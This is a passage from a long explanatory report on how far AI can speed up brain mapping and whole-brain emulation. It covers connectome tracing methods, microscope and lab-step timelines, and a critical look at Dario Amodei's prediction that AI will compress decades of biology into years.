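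For the mouse, gains from software are harder to separate from gains from better imaging. PATHFINDER's tenfold reduction in errors comes from software, because the figure compares tracing methods. But the proofreading rate behind the 84-fold figure also depends on images from a new type of microscope, which scans the tissue with many electron beams at once and removes thin layers with a beam of ions. Cleaner images with fewer missing layers are easier for any program to trace, so some of the credit for faster proofreading belongs to the microscope's builders.

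Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Researchers soak the brain in a gel that swells in water, stretching the tissue to as much as 20 times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes can then show details that previously required electron microscopes. They can also show colour, so researchers can label particular proteins and see, for example, whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Standard electron microscope images show little of this.

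In 2025 researchers using LICONN, one such method, showed that they could trace neurons in expanded mouse tissue about as accurately as in electron microscope images. They did the tracing with flood-filling networks, which Google had developed for electron microscopy, and then proofread the result by hand. They therefore still needed both AI and people, even with cheaper microscopes.

E11 Bio combines expansion with protein barcodes. Viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own random combination. Coloured antibodies make the combination visible under a microscope. If an axon disappears at a damaged slice, software can look for the same barcode on the other side instead of guessing from the axon's shape. In a pilot study of the mouse hippocampus, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) found that barcodes made the tracing of labelled neurons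 more accurate.

Barcodes don't have to be unique to be useful, because neurons are most likely to be confused with ones they touch. With 25 proteins that are each present or absent, about 34 million codes are possible, or one for every two neurons in a mouse brain. If the codes were evenly spread and each neuron connected to 4,000 others, fewer than 10,000 of the mouse's 70 million neurons would share a code with a neuron they connect to.

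Getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder. One of the better viruses for delivery through the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the cells in the brain, and the method doesn't help trace neurons that receive no barcode. The proteins also have to spread evenly through each cell, or the far end of an axon may seem to have a different code from the cell body. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues judged that barcoding a whole brain was not yet possible. An AI model might help design a better virus, but researchers would still have to test it in animals.

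The AI that traces neurons also differs from the AI that helped with the Minecraft fly. Flood-filling networks and PATHFINDER are specialised programs that small teams trained on brain images. A new version of Claude or GPT doesn't make them more accurate, although it may help engineers write the next tracing program sooner. Progress in tracing still depends on a small group of specialists and the neurons that people have checked for them.

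### Mouse projects in late 2026

No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses. The largest detailed reconstruction in the mouse is the MICrONS cubic millimetre, most of which nobody has proofread. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Wellcome's report recommended mapping the whole brain in 10 to 15 years, which would mean finishing between 2033 and 2038.

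Researchers are also mapping brains that are harder to trace than the fly's but easier than the mouse's. Google has mapped the brain of a larval zebrafish, and 新智元 describes a map of about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish as the first connectome of a whole vertebrate brain. That map includes recordings of activity from the same fish, which makes it especially useful for emulation. In 2024 Wellcome funded a project in Cambridge, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, to move from the first vertebrate connectomes to the mouse.

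Experts disagree about how close researchers are to a complete map of the mouse brain. Schons thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could lead to one in about five years for $100 million. That is at most half of what Wellcome expected imaging alone to cost, so the estimate depends on both better software and replacing electron microscopes with light microscopes. Januszewski and Rieger, who work on PATHFINDER, wrote in April 2026 that reconstructing entire mammalian brains "remains far out of reach". Google had recently begun to map a small section of mouse brain.

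The two views may differ partly because Schons describes what the methods could do together, while Google's researchers describe what anyone can do today. Nobody has yet combined whole-brain expansion, barcodes in nearly every neuron and automatic tracing in one mouse. The American programme's first large scans should give a better idea of what electron microscopy costs and whether PATHFINDER saves as much labour across many cubic millimetres as it did in one block of cortex.

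## The physical steps: animals, tissue and microscopes

By E11 Bio's figures, mapping a mouse brain would take seven years without proofreading, and imaging would take up five of them. Before imaging can start, researchers have to raise a mouse, operate on it, record from its neurons, preserve its brain and cut it into slices. AI tools can help people plan and check this work, but researchers spend much of the time waiting for tissue to grow or heal, for chemicals to soak in, or for a microscope to finish.

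### From a newborn mouse to a block of resin

The MICrONS consortium's mouse was born on 19 December 2017, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Surgeons put a window in its skull when it was 64 days old. Researchers recorded from it for six days, starting 11 days after the operation. They then flew it overnight to another laboratory and preserved its brain when the mouse was 87 days old.

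This was quick because the mouse had made its own calcium sensor from birth. It carried two added genes, which breeders combine by crossing two lines of mice. A mouse generation takes about ten weeks, so each further gene can add months. For *Pupil size modulation drives retinal activity in mice and shapes human perception*, researchers used a virus instead and waited five to eight weeks after injecting it before opening the skull.

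Recovery times after skull surgery vary a lot. The MICrONS mouse had at least one day to recover. The wait was two to three weeks in *Oligodendrocytes and myelin limit neuronal plasticity in visual cortex* and at least 18 days in *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, where some of the mice also began making a sensor during that time. Some of these waits may be longer than necessary. An AI model that compared many laboratories' records might find the shortest safe wait, but it couldn't make a wound heal faster.

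The MICrONS mouse only had to watch videos, but a mouse that has to make decisions needs training, which usually starts after a week of getting used to being handled and working for water. The mice in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* trained for an hour a day, five days a week, on a task in which the better of two choices kept changing, and typically took 4 to 12 weeks to become proficient. Laboratories can train many mice at once, as they did with 139 animals for *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, but this doesn't shorten the time each mouse takes to learn.

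Recording sessions are fairly short, lasting between 45 minutes and two hours in *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus*. AI already does much of the work that follows recording. In the MICrONS recordings, software outlined about 125,000 possible cells, and a trained classifier rejected 8% of them as errors.

Preserving the brain takes longer than recording from it. The MICrONS researchers cut out a slab of brain 1.2 millimetres thick and left it in fixative for 12 to 48 hours. They then spent about 15 hours treating it with heavy metals, which make cell membranes visible to an electron microscope, and with solvents that remove the water. After that, they soaked it in resin five times, for at least a day each time, and hardened the resin in an oven for four days. These steps take at least ten days in total, and extra effort doesn't shorten the soaking.

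A whole brain is harder to stain because the chemicals have further to travel. In 2020 *The Mind of a Mouse* listed staining a whole mouse brain evenly among the unsolved problems. Collins and colleagues report that better staining methods have since largely solved this problem.

Some experiments need neurons in a dish instead of a brain. An emulation that learns has to include the rules by which synapses change, and researchers can study these by stimulating cultured neurons and then examining their molecules. Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature, so a laboratory can run only 4 to 12 successive rounds of experiments a year. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, according to rough estimates made with an AI model's help, and nobody knows whether a million would be enough.

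### Twelve days of cutting

A machine cut the MICrONS block into 27,972 slices and collected them on tape. The cutting was automatic, but people watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days so they could stop the machine before a fault ruined several slices in a row.

Several slices landed on damaged tape, and later the knife bumped and nicked the block. Because of these two accidents, the consortium left the first 7,931 slices, 28% of the total, out of its reconstruction. It then installed a camera to inspect each piece of tape before a slice landed on it. In the part of the block it used, it lost about 0.1% of the slices and never two in a row.

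Five electron microscopes then took about six months to photograph the slices. If each step had followed the last without a break, the work from the mouse's birth to the final image would have taken about nine and a half months. With 100 microscopes, the imaging would have taken nine days and all the work about four months. Twenty times as many microscopes would have made the work only about 2.5 times as fast.

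The real project took much longer. The consortium collected the data between 2018 and 2020 and formally released them in April 2025, according to the Allen Institute's *Electron Microscopy*. MICrONS Explorer's *Publications from the MICrONS Datasets* puts the whole project at seven years, including the time spent developing many of the methods.

### How many microscopes a brain needs

A microscope-year is one microscope running for a year. Schons reports that Wellcome expected 20 electron microscopes to image a mouse brain in about five years, or about 100 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a five-year scan would take 40 to 50 microscopes with 91 beams each, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. They base this on a project that plans to use two such microscopes for five years to image up to 10 cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of a mouse brain. Scaling that project up directly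 would take 100 microscopes, so they presumably expect later projects to use the machines more efficiently.

Collins and colleagues used speeds published by different laboratories. Their results, in the table, count only the purchase price of the microscopes.

| Type of microscope | Price of each | One microscope, mouse brain | $100 million of microscopes, mouse brain | $100 million of microscopes, human brain |
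|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated electron microscope | $250,000 | 1,500 years | 3.75 years | 9,000 years |
| Electron microscope with 61 beams | $4 million | 438 years | 17.5 years | 42,000 years |
| Electron microscope with a movable beam (projected) | $500,000 | 140 years | 8 months | 1,700 years |
| Light microscope and expanded tissue (hypothetical) | $300,000 | 4.7 years | 5 days | 34 years |

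The microscope with a movable beam photographs nine neighbouring areas before it has to move the slice. This engineering improvement made imaging about ten times as fast as with the older automated microscopes, with no obvious contribution from AI.

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. On Wellcome's figures, 20 electron microscopes would take five years to image a mouse brain. At that rate a human brain would take 240,000 microscope-years, or about 190,000 if the mouse brain took four years. Imaging a human brain in five years would therefore require roughly 40,000 to 50,000 microscopes.

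Storage would also be a problem. Collins and colleagues calculate that disks for the raw images of a mouse brain would cost about $940,000 at 2023 prices, and those for a human brain $2.3 billion. The Allen Institute considers electron microscopy reasonable for a whole mouse brain but believes the amount of data makes it impossible for a human brain. For human brains, the institute is working on a coarser map that would show only the large axons.

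### What expansion changes

Expanding the tissue often takes less than a week, and light microscopes can be much faster than electron microscopes. But the LICONN team needed 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain and about 890,000 years to image a human brain, which is several times longer than Wellcome's figure for electron microscopes.

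LICONN used an ordinary laboratory microscope, and faster ones exist. ExA-SPIM, a microscope for large pieces of expanded tissue, records 946 million voxels a second, compared with LICONN's 17 million. If someone could combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's level of detail, one microscope would take about 7 years to scan a mouse brain and about 16,000 years to scan a human brain. With 16,000 such microscopes, a human brain could be scanned in a year. At ExA-SPIM's price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $2.8–4 billion.

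Nobody has built that combination, and it may not keep the full speed. ExA-SPIM is fast partly because its images are coarse. Even with 24-fold expansion, each voxel would cover about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres of the original brain, which Collins and colleagues think is probably too coarse for tracing every neuron. Expansion also spreads the fluorescent labels more thinly, so the microscope may need longer to collect enough light. To label more proteins than they can see at once, researchers have to stain and image the tissue again. The figure of 16,000 microscope-years is therefore a reasonable target for instrument builders, but a poor estimate of what a laboratory could do now.

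Expanded tissue is also awkward to handle. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long, so researchers would have to cut it into blocks. They have no reliable way to do this without damaging the tissue at the cuts. Another rough estimate, made with an AI model's help, is that a one-year scan would need 1,000 to 2,000 people to process 1.2 million blocks, assuming the cutting problem can be solved.

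### Which steps get shorter

More money lets a laboratory run more of almost every step in parallel, but it shortens only a few steps. Some of the AI uses in the table are possible with current tools but may not be routine yet.

| Step | Time | What more money does | What AI can help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding | About 10 weeks per generation | Provides more mice | Planning crosses |
| Recovery from surgery | 1 day to 3 weeks | Provides more mice | Spotting complications |
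| Training | 4–12 weeks | Provides more trained mice | Adjusting the task to each mouse |
| Recording | Days | Provides more recordings | Choosing what to show the mouse, finding cells |
| Growing neurons | 1–3 months | Provides more dishes | Choosing experiments |
| Staining and embedding | At least 10 days | Provides more samples | Checking for uneven staining |
| Expansion | Often under a week | Provides more samples | Checking for distortion |
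| Cutting | 12 days for MICrONS | Shortens it, if the tissue can be divided | Spotting faults early |
| Imaging | 6 months for MICrONS | Shortens it almost in proportion | Controlling the microscope, rejecting bad images |

AI has made the most difference to imaging, which is also the slowest step. In *SmartEM*, Meirovitch, Chandok and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to control an electron microscope as it ran. The microscope first scans a slice quickly. Software then predicts where the quick image is too poor for accurate tracing, and the microscope rescans only those places more slowly. Most of a slice is easy to trace, so this saves a lot of time.

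Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the method can make a common single-beam microscope about ten times as fast, and that with further improvements such a microscope could match a rare and very expensive one. If all imaging became ten times as fast, E11 Bio's seven years without proofreading would fall to two and a half. It is less clear whether the method would speed up a multi-beam microscope as much, because all the beams normally scan together.

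Software can also keep microscopes running day and night, as it did for MICrONS. Programs checked the images as they arrived, and the team photographed a slice again if its images failed. Without these checks, the team might not have noticed a blurred image until the tracing software failed months later.

Better planning could reduce failures, but how much time this saves depends on how a laboratory works. The MICrONS team operated on 31 mice, kept eight as candidates and sliced one for the final map. A program that predicted the best mouse in advance would have saved money and spared animals, but it would have saved little time because the team could prepare the mice in parallel.

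By contrast, Schons reports that researchers made hundreds of trial-and-error attempts before they managed to record from a larval zebrafish and then image the same fish's brain. If they had to learn from each attempt before making the next, avoiding half the failures could have saved them a lot of time. AI would help most with this kind of work, if the reasons for failure appear in data a model can read.

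### One chance per brain

Mapping a brain destroys it, so researchers can't go back to the living animal for a recording they forgot to make. If they ruin the tissue, they also waste the surgery, training and recordings that came before. This is why the MICrONS team prepared so many mice for one map.

Slices of preserved tissue collected on tape survive the electron microscope, so a laboratory can photograph them again in more detail. Other methods remove each layer after imaging it, either with a beam of ions or, in one light-microscopy method, by dissolving the gel with ultraviolet light. This avoids handling thousands of fragile slices, but software has to find any fault in an image before the layer is removed. Fast automatic checks are therefore more valuable for these methods than for slices on tape.

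X-rays might eventually reduce the damage, since they can pass through much thicker tissue. Researchers have used them to see details smaller than 40 nanometres, enough to make out single synapses. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody can yet image large volumes at this resolution.

A more serious mistake would be to scan a brain without technical errors but fail to record something an emulation needs, such as the type of receptor at each synapse. Software could recover the missing information later only by inferring it from what the scan did record. A laboratory can scan another fly or fish, but with a human brain it would have lost a project costing billions of dollars and the only copy of that person's wiring.

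Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend first collecting very detailed data from worms, fish and flies to find out which details matter. Wellcome likewise wants researchers to reduce the risks before attempting a whole mouse brain, and to map many smaller pieces of mouse brain as well. Some of these tests have to follow others. If each took four months, as the MICrONS steps could with 100 microscopes, five successive tests on small pieces of mouse brain would take 20 months. AI might help researchers learn more from each test and so run fewer, but they couldn't use it to confirm in advance that a method works on a whole brain.

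### Permission, supply and skill

Welfare rules limit how fast researchers can work with animals. A committee has to approve the experiments, which in Britain also come under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986. Researchers often use thirst to train mice, but they can't withhold water until a mouse learns. *Citric Acid Water as an Alternative to Water Restriction for High-Yield Mouse Behavior* describes giving mice extra water on days when they didn't earn enough during the task. In *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, researchers checked the animals' health and weight throughout the preparation and excluded four of 210 because of problems such as pain or weight loss. A language model can draft an application to a committee or monitor the weights, but the mice still need rest and water.

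Human tissue is far harder to get. Surgeons sometimes remove small pieces of healthy cortex to reach diseased tissue underneath, and one such piece, about a cubic millimetre, took 326 days to image. Whole brains come only from people who have died, and cells begin to break down before anyone can preserve the tissue, often hours later. Researchers also can't breed people to carry a calcium sensor or open a window in a healthy person's skull to record from tens of thousands of neurons. Even a perfect map of a donor's brain would lack the matching recordings that MICrONS has for its mouse.

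Much of the work also depends on skills that people learn through years of practice, such as opening a skull without damaging the brain or noticing that a knife is about to fail. Written protocols leave out much of this knowledge, so a language model that has read all of them may still lack it. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. Robots could take over some of the handling, and tape-collecting machines already have. But people still had to stay beside the MICrONS machine day and night, and an automated laboratory would have to match their judgement as well as their manual skill.

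## Whether AI can compress decades of biology into years

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks a strong enough AI could get around most of these delays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that biologists would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace, and he expected the same in neuroscience. But he was describing AI that could do nearly everything a biologist does, not the tools researchers have now. Even with such AI, he thought copying a human brain into software would probably take more than ten years.

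### A country of geniuses

Amodei calls this stronger system powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work by itself for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people which experiments to do. Amodei sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such an AI would count as AGI, so his 5 to 10 years would begin only after AGI arrives.

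Today's models fit part of this description. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that AI has solved open problems in mathematics but has not sped up drug discovery or experimental biology nearly as much. Amodei kept the same definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away.

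The argument for a tenfold speed-up rests on a claim about how biology advances. Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as better microscopes, cheap DNA sequencing and CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He believes that many more talented researchers could find them at least ten times as fast, for four reasons:

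- The same few people often make several of them, which points to skill rather than luck.
- Many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.
- Many began as small projects that few people thought promising, so money was not the main obstacle.
- Most do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once.

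These reasons are somewhat persuasive, but they come from looking back at successes. Scientists who make one great discovery also get more money, better equipment and stronger students, which helps them make the next. And an idea that seems obvious 25 years later may have looked no better at the time than many others that failed.

The prediction also depends on the rest of biology speeding up. If major discoveries supply half of all progress and come ten times as fast, while everything else continues at its old pace, total progress is 5.5 times as fast, so ten years would bring 55 years of progress. Amodei expects more because he thinks everything else mostly follows from the major discoveries.

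Expansion microscopy, one of his own examples from neuroscience, shows how long it can take to follow up an idea. The gel that swells the tissue resembles the absorbent material in nappies, so someone might well have thought of the method years earlier. But ten years passed between the first report of the method, in 2015, and the LICONN team's accurate tracing of mouse neurons. An AI that had thought of the method sooner would still have needed much of that decade's laboratory work.

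Amodei accounts for such delays in his list of five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to hold powerful AI back at first and to matter less as it finds ways around them. For example, it might learn from experiments on cells in a dish what once required a live animal.

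Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could make 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers have to learn from one experiment before designing the next. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, with a great deal of work done in parallel. In neuroscience, a small mapping experiment might take four months even with 100 microscopes. At that rate, researchers could run 30 in succession in ten years, but only three in one year.

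### Slow cells, missing data and late failures

Niko McCarty, a biology writer, shares much of Amodei's hope but thinks the main obstacles are in the laboratory. McCarty points out in *Levers for Biological Progress* that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. Experiments are also expensive. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen since 2020. A gene for one human protein still costs several hundred dollars.

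McCarty also doubts that biologists have enough data for a superintelligent AI to reason from. They usually can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. *E. coli* is the most widely studied microbe, yet nobody knows what hundreds of its genes do. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal. A cleverer scientist with the same data might not have predicted either result.

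Amodei makes a similar point about particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Greater intelligence would help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The disagreement is therefore about how many biological problems resemble CRISPR, where the facts were available and someone had to connect them, and how many resemble particle physics. Much of brain emulation seems closer to particle physics, since nobody can deduce the wiring of a particular mouse's brain from published papers.

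Many drugs fail late in development, during clinical trials. According to OpenAI, these trials now take nearly seven and a half years on average, so a drug entering an average trial would still be in it five years later. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months. But Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that chronic diseases develop over years or decades. Researchers testing a drug meant to prevent organ failure may have to wait to see which patients develop it.

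Emulation does not require clinical trials, one of the slowest parts of biomedical research. But it can still fail late, for example if a finished brain scan lacks information needed for the model.

### Thirty steps in a row

Schons has similar doubts about emulation. He does not expect AI's gains to multiply across dozens of dependent steps. He calls emulation "fundamentally not a digital process" because chemistry and physics determine how fast the main steps can go. New findings could also add work, for example if models turn out to need hundreds of different molecular labels instead of a few.

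Speed-ups in separate steps of a project do not multiply together. By Amdahl's law, making 20 of 30 equally long steps ten times as fast would make the whole project only 2.5 times as fast.

But gains in reliability do multiply. If each of the 30 steps works 95% of the time and any failure ruins the attempt, only about 21% of attempts succeed, so a team needs nearly five attempts on average. If AI halved the failure rate at every step, 47% of attempts would succeed and the team would need about two. If it did so at only half the steps, the team would need about three. For a project with many dependent steps, preventing mistakes could therefore save more time than doing any one step faster.

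Laboratory failures may be hard to prevent, because many have causes that nobody has recorded. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory needed six months to find out why a project kept failing. A chemical from a rubber gasket was leaking into the dishes and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques thinks a robot would have to pick up a dish and notice the oily residue. Until robots can do this, he expects people to stay closely involved.

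### When thinking can replace an experiment

Even if experiments stay slow, scientists might need fewer of them. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment.

AI could save a lot of time when researchers are searching for a single answer. If a problem has 100 possible explanations and a laboratory can test ten a year in random order, finding the right one takes about five years on average. If an AI model could reliably rank the right explanation in its top ten, the average would fall to about half a year, even though each experiment would take as long as before.

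Tracing every neuron in a mouse requires imaging its whole brain, so using AI to choose what to image wouldn't save much time. AI could help more with choosing experiments to find out which details an emulation needs, since researchers could test the most likely ones first. It could therefore greatly shorten the research that comes before a whole-brain scan without shortening the scan much.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that every simulation and every round of debate between AI agents still takes money and energy. Plentiful reasoning therefore also creates the problem of deciding which ideas deserve more thought and when to stop thinking and start testing.

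Amodei's other main reply is that researchers can do many things at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* uses a robot factory to show the limit of working in parallel. Engineers can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many join the staff, because they have to find improvements, then install and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would change this by letting the engineers test many ideas at once.

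More than a hundred scientists are working on a simulator for biology, a virtual cell accurate enough to replace some experiments on real cells. McCarty hopes to see one but thinks researchers will first have to run many more real experiments to learn how cells work. This problem is worse in neuroscience, because a simulator that could replace most experiments on a mouse's brain would be close to an emulation of that brain, so it can't be a shortcut to making one. A model of one brain area could still help researchers decide which experiments in that area to skip.

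AI might also help people invent faster tools. McCarty calculates that even a 10% improvement in a common laboratory method could save millions of hours a year, because the United States has more than 500,000 life science researchers. Some biologists could replace *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in less than ten. Neuroscientists who study the mouse cortex cannot make a similar switch, because no animal with the same brain grows twice as fast.

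### Seven hours a week

In a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, respondents estimated that today's much weaker AI tools saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. The survey is part of *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026) by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, many of whom work for Google. The paper also examines 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's language model, and more than 2,600 specialised AI models.

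About 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and collecting data. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 25% had a shrinking one. A longer backlog can still be useful, because a scientist with more ideas can choose better ones to test. But it suggests that, for many scientists, AI speeds up having ideas more than testing them.

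Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work in 33 hours, a labour uplift of about 1.2 (40/33). The true gain may be smaller, because scientists have to check what AI produces. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the savings on checking. If someone spent a quarter of the savings on checking and had not already subtracted that time from the seven hours, their uplift would be about 1.15.

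The effect on a whole field would be smaller still. The neuroscientist with the ten-week project worked for four weeks and waited for six. An uplift of 1.2 would cut her four weeks of work to about three and a third, making the whole project 1.07 times as fast. A ten-year research programme with the same balance of work and waiting would finish about eight months early.

This 1.2 and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's research staff reported in March measure different things. Anthropic asked its staff how much they produced compared with what they would have produced without AI. Codreanu and colleagues asked about hours saved, which may lead people to think only of tasks they already did. A researcher with a fourfold uplift might find that question confusing. She does in 10 hours what used to take 40, so she could answer 30 hours. She could also answer 120, because her 40-hour week now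 produces what would have taken 160 hours.

The two groups also differ in their experience with AI. Anthropic's staff build AI tools and had early access to the company's best model. Codreanu and colleagues recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, but these scientists did not have the same access or practice. These differences, rather than the field of research, therefore explain part of the gap between 1.2 and 4. Both figures also rely on people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. A fair comparison would give machine learning researchers and neuroscientists the same tools and ask them the same question, or preferably time them on real work.

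Fields also vary widely around the seven-hour average. Codreanu attributes this to some results being much easier to check than others. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about a protein, biologists have to make the protein and test it in a living system. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu added that discovery still depends partly on tasks that AI may not yet do well.

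Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The study compared seven fields, including biology and computer science, but did not treat neuroscience separately. R&D World describes a similar pattern in industry, which has adopted AI faster for document work than for laboratory work. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, 54% thought AI was delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting.

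Scientists are nonetheless optimistic. In a survey that accompanied the ChatGPT study, about 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers show that Amodei's hope has become widespread, but not whether he is right.

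### The right idea in two days

One case supports Amodei's claim that good ideas are available to anyone clever enough to have them. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade with his team working out how some drug-resistant bacteria spread their resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he asked Co-Scientist, one of Google DeepMind's AI agents, the same question. Within two days, it suggested and ranked five explanations. The one it ranked first was the team's own, that some of these bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts that Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had seen his files, which it had not.

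In two days, Co-Scientist produced the hypothesis from a decade of research, but it did none of the experiments that supported it. Penadés could recognise the right answer only because his team had already done those experiments. If the team had spent half of the decade looking for the idea and half testing it, getting the idea instantly would have halved the time. The company that built Co-Scientist also chose to publicise this success, and a single success can't show how often the top suggestion is wrong.

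Amodei's company, Anthropic, is now trying to make such discoveries. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the lab's opening in September. That month Anthropic announced that its AI agents had discovered an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the announcement has divided opinion. AI is well suited to searching DNA sequences for patterns, but only experiments can establish what a pattern does in a living cell.

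### AI at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) also tested whether language models help beginners with biology tasks in a physical laboratory, by giving a randomly chosen group access to the models. This group was no more likely than the others to complete the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group completed it that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. The models did help beginners grow cells in less time and with fewer attempts, and people with access generally got further through the instructions.

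The benefit was clearer when beginners needed only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The average score on one coding task rose from 0.17 to 0.78, but the models made no clear difference on a test with long written answers. The two experiments used different tasks, so comparing them can't show exactly how much harder it is for AI to help at the bench. Both also involved beginners, and an experienced mouse surgeon may have less to learn from written advice, or may know better what to ask.

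AI has done much better at designing things for other people to test. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported a trial in which two Claude models designed binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. Designing binders for one target has historically taken a specialist weeks or months. The models succeeded with 14 of 15 targets, and 22% to 35% of their individual designs worked.

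A success rate this high reduces the number of experiments a laboratory needs. If 22% of designs work and each has an independent chance, testing ten gives a 92% chance of finding at least one good binder. If only 1% worked, the laboratory would need to test about 250 for the same chance. In this kind of work, reasoning can replace experiments. It might also help with brain mapping, where researchers label particular proteins with molecules that stick to them. But Claude had the advantage that biologists already know a lot about how proteins fold and bind, and that a laboratory can test many small designs side by side.

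Robots could in principle do the testing too. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI agents, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. They can also be extremely expensive. Zou expects automation to become "much harder" when experiments involve animals, as most neural recording does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* described AI systems that make discoveries with little human guidance as at an early stage in 2025.

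None of this disproves Amodei's prediction, because nobody has yet tested AI as capable as he has in mind. Transformer's sceptical article *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* anticipates the reply that billions of superintelligences with armies of robots would design better experiments and need fewer measurements. The evidence from 2026 can't rule this out, but it does show that AI's success at suggesting hypotheses and designing proteins is only weak evidence that it can speed up work with animals and tissue.

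### A compressed century of neuroscience

Progress in neuroscience would not necessarily bring emulation closer. Amodei's main hope for the field is to cure most mental illness, and he expects AI to help in four ways. Drug and genetic research and better behavioural treatments would contribute little to emulation. Measuring and controlling many individual neurons would be more relevant, as would using ideas from AI to understand how the brain computes. He mentions proposals for "molecular ticker tapes", which would record inside each neuron when it had fired. If they worked, researchers might be able to read out the activity of far more neurons than they can now watch with a microscope.

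Amodei also suspects that the details of how individual neurons communicate will not matter for most of the interesting questions about the brain's computations. If he is right, neuroscientists could learn a great deal and help many patients without measuring many of the details that a brain emulation may need. They could also learn from artificial neural networks, which are far easier to experiment on than animals. Amodei notes that researchers found a mechanism inside AI systems that others later rediscovered in mouse brains.

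Schons optimistically estimates that if researchers first succeed with a small brain, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, they could emulate a mouse brain in the 2030s and a human brain by the late 2040s. He warns that the human brain could take 20 to 50 years longer. His forecasts put human brain emulation roughly 20 to 70 years away. If all the remaining work went ten times as fast, it would take two to seven years.

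Yet Amodei puts mind uploading, his term for capturing a human brain in software, outside the 5 to 10 years. Either he expects it to need more work than Schons does, or he doesn't expect a tenfold speed-up to apply to it. He says only that it faces major technological and social obstacles, even with powerful AI. Uploading also usually means copying a particular person, with all their memories, while Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains.

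*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a more recent analysis of brain scanning, gives a reason to expect a smaller speed-up. It argues that the physical steps of preserving, slicing and expanding tissue would remain even with unlimited automation, and it describes the main constraint as the capacity to process tissue in parallel. A country of geniuses could design better machines, but it would still have to get them built, test them on real brains and wait for the results.

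## How little neural recording exists compared with text

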